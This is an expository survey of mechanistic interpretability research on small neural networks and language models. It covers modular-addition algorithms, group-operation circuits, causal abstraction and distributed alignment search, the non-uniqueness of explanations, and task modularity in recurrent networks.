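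The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock does not. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.71 for 0 and 3, and zero for 1 and 7. If p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. Networks compensate by using several frequencies, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another.

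Zhong and colleagues used these differences to define two measurements. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change in the embedding of a affects the scores with how the same change in the embedding of b does. The effects are the same in the Pizza but generally differ in the Clock. Distance irrelevance is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on the difference between a and b.

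| | Constant attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

They also removed all but one circle from the embeddings of the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

They adjusted how much of the attention could vary and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two procedures. Networks used the Clock when enough of their attention could vary, and wider networks needed more variable attention to do so. A network's design thus influenced which procedure it learned, although the training task was the same.

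Many networks did not clearly use either procedure. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. In some, the numbers lay along a line or a twisting curve, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later research. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across seven studies of modular addition, one of which is theirs. The circle is certainly common, but the low pass rates show that the task does not guarantee it. The mathematics tells researchers which units would work, and they still have to check which ones a given network has. (There are also formal proofs that many algorithms can fit a single network, which the next section takes up.)

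### One algorithm or two

The discovery of the Pizza counted against the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal solutions. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search procedure, one with a queue and the other with a linked list.

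Their abstract algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a calculation with remainders into several smaller ones. For example, because 12 is 3 × 4, we can add 7 and 8 modulo 12 using their remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, and the only number below 12 that does both is 3. Each small calculation picks out a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder, and the answer is the number that the cosets share.

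A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, sets of numbers close together on a circle with a particular frequency. With p = 59 and frequency 17, the nearest neighbours of 0 are 7 and 52, followed by 14 and 45, then 21 and 38. With frequency 3, they are 20 and 39, then 19 and 40, then 1 and 58. Only 0 itself is within three steps of 0 on both circles. Real neurons respond more gradually and over a wider range, but a network can narrow down the answer in the same way by combining enough frequencies.

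McCracken and colleagues proved a formula for how many frequencies modular addition takes if they are chosen at random. For p = 113, it implies that six frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer will outscore every other by more than a tenth of its own score. For p of about a million, 13 are enough. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew slowly with p, roughly as its logarithm. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trained embeddings instead used every available frequency, and the researchers could not explain why.

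Networks trained with p = 66, which is not prime, provided further support. They tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the cosets are exact. In Clock, Pizza and simpler networks, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with formulas of this kind preserved accuracy under a wide range of training conditions.

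Several of the same researchers then made the stronger claim that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to the MLP neurons. In both networks, the neurons of one frequency represented the pairs of numbers as points on a disc, as the Pizza requires, whereas the Clock would have put them on the edge of a circle. The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and got similar results.

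That conclusion does not undermine the ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found after the ReLU in the MLP, because the dispute is about earlier steps, particularly whether attention has already multiplied the cosines and sines. The dispute also depends partly on which part of the network one examines. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined groups of neurons, whereas distance irrelevance describes the final scores, which did differ between the two published networks. The abstract algorithm leaves out details that can matter. Unlike the Pizza description, it does not predict that a network reduced to one circle will fail on nearly opposite numbers.

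He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how neurons combine to produce the answer. Their networks add the two inputs before the neurons. Writing w for 2πk/p, the input to one neuron is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

where φ is the neuron's phase, which shifts its wave to one side. The last factor contains half the sum, like the Pizza's midpoint. Their theory replaces ReLU with squaring, which doubles that angle and so produces a term in cos(w(a + b) + 2φ). If the neuron's outgoing weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), it supports the right answer, but with errors that depend on φ. In the trained networks, which did use ReLU, the outgoing phase was indeed twice the incoming one. The phases within a frequency group were also spread evenly around the circle, so the errors cancelled and left a score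 that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)). One neuron gives a noisy vote, and the whole group is needed for a reliable answer.

They also explained why particular frequencies appear. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies. During training, the frequency that starts out strongest and with the best-matched phases grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) describes the same concentration on one frequency in networks that add several remainders at once, for example after division by 3 and by 5.

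The number of neurons involved in the computation can vary widely even when the algorithm is the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with p = 31 and 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. With a common training method, the computation was concentrated in about 154 of these neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of the same size, the computation was spread over about 254, although the network used the same circular algorithm and was only about two percentage points less accurate. A list of the important neurons would therefore have differed between the networks, while a description in terms of angles would have applied to both. Their tests also ruled out the Pizza algorithm in these networks. This is compatible with the disc result, because their networks received the two numbers separately, and Moisescu-Pareja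 and colleagues had found a torus rather than a disc in networks of that kind.

### Two accounts of networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 permutations of five objects. Doing two permutations in a row always gives another permutation, and a network can learn to predict which. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the earlier analysis to groups of this kind.

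Their explanation uses representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. A rotation by an angle is the simplest case. They proposed that the network converts its two inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer. The right answer gives the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace (the sum of the numbers on the diagonal). For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, so the formula for modular addition is a special case.

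In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. A typical coset contains the 24 permutations that move a given object to a given place. In their account, the two inputs' contributions to a neuron cancel if the combined permutation is in that neuron's coset. Otherwise, the neuron activates and raises the scores of the answers outside the coset, so the network finds the answer largely by elimination.

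Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. Every network Wu's team examined had both properties. But neither account explained how the neurons work together. The account based on representations did not explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and the account based on cosets allowed many possible weights, some of which would give wrong answers.

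A more specific proposal describes the circuit geometrically. Each permutation of four objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its corners among the same four positions. For five objects, the corresponding figure has five corners in four-dimensional space. The proposed circuit has 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of corners, including pairs of a corner with itself. The neurons' weights in such a circuit have both of the properties that the earlier teams had noticed.

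This structure also explains why networks learn one of the two four-dimensional representations for five objects much more often than the other, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The smallest suitable figure has five corners for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Neither earlier account had predicted this difference.

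### Proofs of accuracy as a test of an explanation

Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations in a way that does not rely on judgment about whether a description fits. If someone really understands how a network works, they should be able to prove that it gets a certain share of its answers right, with less work than trying every input. The method has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
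2. Calculate by how much the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the greatest possible difference between the scores of the idealised network and those of the real one.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the difference. The real network must be right on all of these.

A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because its idealised network will differ too much from the real one. Under the explanation by corners, the problem is also symmetrical, so checking the idealised network on one input covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations.

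They trained 100 networks and tried to prove the accuracy of each. With the coset explanation, they could prove only that accuracy was at least zero per cent, and they could not get a useful guarantee from the other earlier explanation either. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for trying every pair. For about half of the networks, it also guaranteed only zero. When they examined these failures, they found that many of the networks had a different structure, such as missing neurons for some pairs of corners. Through the failed proofs, the researchers had thus found networks they did not understand, although all of them shared the properties that the earlier teams had reported.

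A good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and a more skilful choice might have given the coset explanation a better guarantee. Interventions, by contrast, can seem to support an explanation that is wrong. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, but on a network where they knew the explanation could not be correct. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the original results were only weak evidence for the explanation.

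In their later argument for one universal algorithm, McCracken and colleagues cite the coset circuits in permutation networks as support for extending their approximate cosets to all groups. They also treat the coset account as a refutation of the one based on representations. Wu and colleagues' evidence indicates that the two accounts are compatible and that cosets alone do not explain how these networks reach their answers. McCracken and colleagues present the extension as a conjecture and have not tested the groups between those for modular addition and those for permutations.

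For networks this small, the proofs save less than two seconds. They would be more valuable for large networks, where nobody can try every input, but they require an explanation precise enough to use in place of the whole network. Wu and colleagues had such an explanation for only about half of their networks. All of their networks had a single hidden layer and a task that mathematicians can describe completely.

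## Testing a written algorithm against a language model

For modular addition, researchers could use mathematics to draw up a short list of variables to look for. Most of what a language model does has no such theory. A researcher can still guess how the model might do a task, write the guess as an algorithm with named variables, and test whether parts of the model behave like those variables. These tests are based on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

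*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects this to the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out an algorithm. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that it must be possible to label the system's states so that they follow each other in the same order as the algorithm's steps. Critics replied that this was far too easy to satisfy, because with a free choice of labels even the successive states of a rock would match the steps of any program. David Chalmers therefore required the system to have separate parts that affect each other as the parts of the computation do.

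Geiger and colleagues use interventions to make this requirement precise. Let L be the physical system or network, H the algorithm, and i an intervention on L. A map τ translates states of L into values of H's variables, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H is an abstraction of L if

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i)

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same answer as translating the intervention first and carrying it out on the algorithm. Labels that fit only the normal sequence of states generally fail, because the condition also covers what would happen if something changed.

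### Four algorithms for a price check

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested algorithms this way on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say yes if a price lay between two amounts, and no otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly about 85 per cent of the time. They kept the two amounts between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart because the model made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger.

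The researchers wrote down four algorithms that Alpaca might be using. All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses. Interchange interventions can help distinguish them. An interchange intervention replaces a value computed from one input, the base, with the corresponding value from another input, the source. The four algorithms give different outputs after this replacement, and these can be compared with Alpaca's.

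Suppose the base question is whether 3.50 lies between 2.00 and 5.00, and the answer is yes. The question in source A is whether 1.00 lies between 2.00 and 5.00, and the question in source B is whether 7.00 lies between 6.00 and 9.00.

| Algorithm | Variable copied from the source | Prediction with source A | Prediction with source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Is the price above the lower bound? | No | Yes |
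| Both bounds | The same (a second variable records whether the price is below the upper bound) | No | Yes |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the two bounds | Yes | No |
| Bracket | The two bounds together | Yes | No |

In the algorithm with both bounds, the variables "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" are both "yes" for the base. In source A, 1.00 is not above 2.00, so the lower-bound variable is "no". Copying that "no" into the base changes the prediction from yes to no, because the algorithm answers yes only when both variables are "yes".

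The midpoint algorithm returns yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the distance between the bounds. The midpoint is 3.50 in both the base and source A, so the algorithm predicts that copying it from source A won't change the answer. Copying the midpoint from source B changes it to 7.50. The price is then 4.00 away, more than the permitted 1.50, so the predicted answer becomes no.

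The algorithm with a separate variable for only the lower-bound comparison is a less detailed version of the one with variables for both, because it leaves the upper-bound comparison inside the final step. Both algorithms can be true of the same network.

The score for an algorithm is its interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the predicted output) ÷ (all swaps tested)

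A score of 1 over every possible pair of inputs would mean that the algorithm matches the network exactly under such swaps, but in practice researchers test only a sample of pairs.

### Distributed alignment search

To carry out a swap in the network, a researcher has to know where the variable is. It may lie along slanting directions, as the tens digit did in the rotated network, so copying single neurons may not work. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation that turns those directions into separate coordinates. For Alpaca, the steps are as follows:

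1. Run the model on the base and the source, and record the 4,096 activations at one layer and one token for each.
2. Rotate both sets of activations with the same table of numbers, R.
3. Replace some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the model and let the model finish its calculation.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R slightly to reduce the error.

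If h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, the new activations are

R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s]

where m is a list with a 1 for each coordinate to copy and a 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two lists number by number. Training changes only the rotation, which has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and leaves Alpaca's weights alone. In the two-digit example, DAS would have to find the turn of 45 degrees that gives the tens digit its own coordinate.

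In the original DAS, the researcher chose in advance how many coordinates each variable should have. Trying every size would have been too slow for a large model. Wu and colleagues' Boundless DAS learns the size together with the rotation. It starts with gradual boundaries, so that m can contain fractions, and sharpens them during training until every coordinate is either copied or left alone. The variables it found in Alpaca each took up 5 to 10 per cent of the activation space.

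One can also learn a subspace from task labels alone, as in the recurrent networks of the next section, but DAS needs a complete hypothesis because the algorithm has to predict the output of every swap. DAS trains the rotation to reproduce those predictions, so it searches for a subspace where the hypothesis holds. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without controls.

### Alpaca's scores and the controls

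Wu and colleagues tried seven of Alpaca's 32 layers and a range of tokens, and ran each search three times. These were the highest scores:

| Algorithm | Highest score | Typical score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both bounds | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The random rotations show how much of each score can be reached without any search. They score higher for the midpoint and bracket algorithms because of how often a swap changes the predicted answer. After allowing for this, the search improved the two boundary algorithms by 0.36 to 0.40 and the others by only 0.10 to 0.12.

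Scores for the boundary algorithms also depended strongly on location. They were high in layer 10 at a token shortly after the price, dropped at the next few tokens, and were high again at the last token before the answer. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparisons near the price and later copies the results to the end of the text. Scores for the less successful algorithms had no such clear pattern.

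Alpaca is right 85 per cent of the time, so an algorithm that is always right can't be expected to match it on every swap. A score can still be slightly above the model's accuracy if the swaps put the model in a better state. On 1,000 questions that Alpaca got wrong, the algorithm with both bounds still scored 0.71, with high scores in similar places. So the model probably makes the same comparisons on these questions and goes wrong at some other point.

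To check that the rotation had not just adapted to its training examples, Wu and colleagues tested it under new conditions:

- They learned a rotation for the lower-bound variable with the bounds 5.49 and 8.49, then used it with 2.51 and 5.51. It scored 0.95, the same as Alpaca's accuracy with the new bounds.
- They put 20 irrelevant passages, written by GPT-4, in front of the instructions. The algorithm with both bounds scored 0.83.
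- They asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". The same algorithm again scored 0.83, although its scores fell in the last few layers, where the model presumably prepares the particular word it will output.

They also applied Boundless DAS to the first layer of a model with Alpaca's architecture and random weights. This model could not do the task, yet some rotations scored as high as 0.69, about the same as always giving the most common answer. The search could also find directions that made the model output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". These accidental rotations scored zero in all the tests with new conditions and on a second random model.

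A score of about 0.7 is possible without any trained mechanism, so the results for the midpoint and bracket algorithms provide little evidence. The evidence for the boundary variables comes as much from the new conditions as from the original scores. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score would not have proved a variable absent, since a rotation can miss variables that the network represents in a highly non-linear way. They could test only the algorithms they had thought of, and even a perfect score would not rule out other correct ones.

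### How an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, a reversible translation between activations and new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation, and more flexible maps raise the old worry that even a rock could count as running any algorithm.

In a small example from Geiger and colleagues, a translation can give a role to a variable that has none. One circuit has four inputs. Its variable B₁ records whether the first two are equal, B₂ records whether the last two are equal, and the output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. Another circuit also records in D₁ whether the first two inputs are equal, but it calculates the final answer, D₂, directly from all four inputs, so D₁ has no effect on the output.

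Suppose we rename D₁ as B₁ and define B₂ as 1 if D₁ and D₂ agree and 0 otherwise. The circuit then passes every test of the original algorithm. For example, if D₁ and D₂ are both 1, B₁ and B₂ are also 1. Setting B₁ to 0 while holding B₂ at 1 changes D₁ to 0, so D₂ must also become 0 for the two to agree. The output changes as predicted, but only because the translation altered D₂ as well.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets five conditions:

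- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is the case for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

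The proof uses the map as a lookup table. In the price questions from before, every input produces different activations at a given layer, so the map can give each input its own code. The base might get (1, 1) and source A (2, 2), so that either coordinate identifies the whole input. Either coordinate therefore determines every variable of any algorithm, since those variables can be computed from the input.

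Copying the first coordinate from the source into the base produces (2, 1). No unaltered input has this code, so the map can translate it back into any activations. The code also identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm with both bounds predicts "no", so its map sends (2, 1) to activations that make the network output "no". For the bracket algorithm, which predicts "yes", a different map sends the same code to activations that make the network output "yes". Both algorithms therefore get a perfect score on the same network.

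The map must also be reversible, so no two codes can lead to the same activations. This is always possible because the codes can be numbered in a list, while the real-valued activations that produce a given output are too numerous to list. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry earlier information forward.

In this construction, the map, rather than the network, computes the answer to each swap. Without a swap, the code translates back into the original activations and the network gives its usual answer, which is why the theorem requires the network to solve the task.

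Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not do their task, a case the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia, a family of language models, with sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. They trained a reversible neural network as the map. With the models' weights still random, the map reached a perfect score at every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Since the score counts only runs with a swap, and every swap passes through the map, the map can supply an answer that the model could not.

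The scores for rotations, by contrast, rose as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, and came close to perfect only once it was fully trained. Even the flexible maps did not succeed with every algorithm in practice. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, an algorithm whose only variable was a copy of the first input stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues put this down to the limited size of their maps, since the network's activations did seem to contain the input.

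### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The theorem shows that a sufficiently elaborate map exists. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations a network has when the maps are simple. They trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive or (XOR) of its two inputs.

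Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on groups of neurons in the network. Of the ways to match an algorithm's variables to neurons, 159 gave a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

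The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. This neuron is an OR gate if an activation of 1 or more counts as "true", but an AND gate if only 2 counts. Because such choices multiply across neurons, each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

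When the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

Some of this excess comes from the experimental setup. The test for circuits is lenient, because a circuit that computes XOR by itself may not be what the full network relies on. The networks also had far more capacity than a single logic gate needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the decrease levelled off after four gates. Language models must fit many tasks into their weights, so they might allow fewer explanations of each one,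 but nobody has shown this. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### The replies and what they cost

One reply is to restrict the map. The lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof is an extremely complicated function that a rotation can't represent. Wu and colleagues used only rotations, so the theorem does not apply directly to their result.

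Searching only with rotations assumes that networks represent variables linearly. A rotation can miss a variable that is represented non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks store some sequences this way. In their network for comparing inputs, rotations found the intermediate results easily in the early layers but much less well in the third, while flexible maps found them almost perfectly in all three. The third layer may still have held the results in a form that rotations could not reach, or the flexible maps may have reconstructed them. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers never settled a similar debate about how complicated a probe should be.

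Linear maps can also give false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a model in which one neuron records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the verb direction is −1 for "is" and 1 for "are". "The man next to the counter" has activations (−2, −1), and "the woman next to the counter" has (2, −1). If we replace the first phrase's component along the direction (1, 1) with the second's, the first phrase's activations become (0, 1), and the model continues with "are". Gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

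They call such a combination a parasite feature. It pairs a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They report that DAS found parasite features in trained language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Another reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. A lookup table would fail this test because it has no entries for them. Geiger and colleagues think the question of which maps to allow is best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the flexible maps' scores fell sharply. The tests with new conditions also exposed Wu and colleagues' accidental rotations.

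This reply requires deciding how new the inputs have to be. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from sentences that were not used to train the map, and only new names revealed the problem. A parasite feature might well pass even that test, because the direction for gender and the direction for the verb could be the same across many sentences. A failure is also ambiguous, since the network may handle the new inputs by another method. Hu and colleagues recommend checking which parts of an explanation remain stable across conditions, and they cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same while the components that carried it out changed. This check requires testing several models or stages of training, which takes more work than computing a single score.

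The third option is to accept that a network can have several valid descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a general fact that the maps between a network and an algorithm are not unique. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition and favour this option, which they call explanatory pluralism. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has two formulations that use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute over whether DAS can work by activating normally dormant pathways. Wu and several co-authors replied that DAS explanations are still useful if they let people predict and control what the model does.

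Pluralism works well for the two boundary algorithms in Alpaca because one is a coarser version of the other. It works less well when descriptions conflict. If one explanation of the XOR network treats a neuron as an OR gate and another as an AND gate, they disagree about what the neuron's middle value means. Someone who only wants to control the output may not care. But a standard that accepts both accounts doesn't help someone who asks whether a model compared a price with the lower bound or only gave an answer consistent with that comparison. Conflicting descriptions can also lead to different predictions outside the tested inputs, as the Clock and the Pizza did for nearly opposite numbers, and a further experiment can then decide between them.

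## Finding a separate part for each task in recurrent networks

Wu and colleagues had to write down an algorithm's variables and steps before they could test it on Alpaca. Neuroscientists often ask the simpler question of whether two tasks depend on different parts of the brain, and for this they need to know only what the tasks are. Researchers have asked the same question about recurrent neural networks, in which neurons feed signals back to one another. The network's state at one moment depends on its state just before, so it can retain information about an input after the input ends.

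Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks of 256 neurons that update every 20 milliseconds of simulated time. Apart from some random noise, the rule is

new h = (1 − α)h + α f(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

where h is the list of activations, u the input, W_rec the weights between neurons, W_in the weights from the input, b the biases and f the activation function. With α = 0.2, a neuron keeps 80 per cent of its old value and takes 20 per cent of the new signal. If its value is 0.5 and the new signal is 1, it moves to 0.6.

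### Double dissociation

If damage to part A of a system harms one task and spares another, part A may be specialised for the first task, or the first task may just be harder and suffer from almost any damage. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing part A harms only the first task and removing part B harms only the second. For instance, some people with brain damage can't recognise faces, while one well-studied patient recognised faces normally but not objects.

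A double dissociation rules out the explanation that one task is simply harder than the other, but it does not prove that either part is dedicated to its task. If disabling one transistor in the 6502 processor stopped only Donkey Kong and disabling another stopped only Pitfall, the pair would meet the definition, even though both transistors do work that any program can use.

### Clusters of neurons and shared dynamics

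In 2019, a group of neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks each, taken mostly from experiments with animals. In one task, Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, DM1, it receives two stimuli and must respond in the direction of the stronger one. An extra input specifies which task to do.

The group measured how much each neuron's activity varied across the different stimuli of a task. For two tasks A and B, they compared these variances with the formula

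(variance in A − variance in B) ÷ (variance in A + variance in B)

A neuron with a variance of 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B scores 0.8, so it is mainly active in task A. A score near zero means the neuron is about equally active in both tasks.

The results depended mostly on the activation function. With softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of ReLU that is always positive, most networks developed clusters of specialised neurons. Each cluster corresponded to a process that several tasks share, such as comparing two stimuli, and silencing it harmed only the tasks that needed that process. With tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, most networks had no such clusters.

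In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) explained the effects of this damage by studying how a network's state moves over time. They searched for fixed points, which are states that stay the same as long as the input does. In a task that requires remembering a direction, the fixed points formed a ring, and the state's position on the ring recorded the direction. During the delay before the response, the ring lay in dimensions of the state space that did not affect the output. At the signal to respond, the ring rotated into dimensions that did.

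They call such a pattern a dynamical motif, and found that networks trained on 15 tasks reused motifs across several of them. To check whether two tasks shared a ring, they gradually changed the input from one task's signal to the other's and followed the fixed points. If the ring moved smoothly without breaking up, they counted it as the same ring. A break would not show that the rings were different, because the ring might still change smoothly along another path between the two inputs.

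Silencing a cluster disrupted the fixed points of the motif it carried and left most others in place. Motifs also helped networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks, one that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze the existing weights and trained only a new task signal, for a task that combined the two requirements. The networks learned it about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that hadn't been trained to respond in the opposite direction learned it much more slowly or not at all.

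Driscoll and colleagues also claimed that tanh networks have similar clusters, only not aligned with single neurons. They argued that motifs that might interfere with each other should lie at right angles. Tanh activations can be negative, so two patterns such as (1, 1) and (1, −1) can be at right angles while sharing both neurons. Without negative values, two patterns can be at right angles only if no neuron is active in both, which pushes motifs toward separate neurons. This may not be the whole explanation, because the 2019 group also found few clusters with a version of tanh that has no negative values. They suspected that the clustering depends on whether a neuron's activity levels off at a maximum.

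The evidence for hidden clusters in tanh networks was correlational. The same stages of the same tasks tended to involve similar neurons in tanh networks and in the others, but nobody had yet removed one of these slanting clusters to see what stopped working.

### Three levels of separation

Saha and colleagues did this experiment. They look for a table of numbers Q that turns the activations h into new coordinates z = Qh, which fall into three blocks:

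z = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

The first block should serve task A and the second task B, while the third, the residual, holds everything else. How freely Q may mix the neurons defines three levels of modularity:

- **Separate neurons.** Q only reorders the neurons, so each one belongs wholly to one block.
- **Rotated subspaces.** Q can be any rotation, so the blocks can lie along slanting directions but must be at right angles to each other.
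- **General linear subspaces.** Q can be any reversible linear map within a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space, so the blocks need not be at right angles.

The levels are nested because every reordering counts as a rotation and every rotation is a reversible linear map. The tens digit in the rotated network from the first section would appear at the second level but not the first.

A network with two neurons shows the difference between the last two levels. Suppose it stores one variable along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0.6, 0.8). If their values are 2 and 5, the activations are 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). If a rotation assigns the first variable to the axis (1, 0), the second variable's axis must be (0, 1). Removing this second axis leaves (5, 0), which erases the second variable but gives the first a value of 5 instead of 2. A general linear map can use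 the two original directions, even though they aren't perpendicular. Removing the second variable then leaves (2, 0), and removing the first leaves (3, 4), which is still 5 along the second variable's direction.

To find Q, Saha and colleagues train it together with two simple readouts, f_A and f_B, each of which is a weighted sum of one block's coordinates. They minimise

error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + λ × penalty

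where the penalty keeps Q within its level. Each block must therefore contain enough information to do its own task. Nothing in the formula stops it from also containing information about the other task. During training, however, they kept whichever version of Q came out best on a rough measure of how much the removals harmed their intended tasks, so separation did influence the choice.

For the test itself, they set one block to zero at every time step, translated the result back into activations with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue. The double dissociation index is

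index = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0)

where S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two removals should harm, and C₁ and C₂ the drops on the tasks they should spare. The smaller intended effect thus has to exceed the larger side effect.

Saha and colleagues, for example, trained ten tanh networks on a different task. The networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, and a signal indicated which of the two to judge.

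| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

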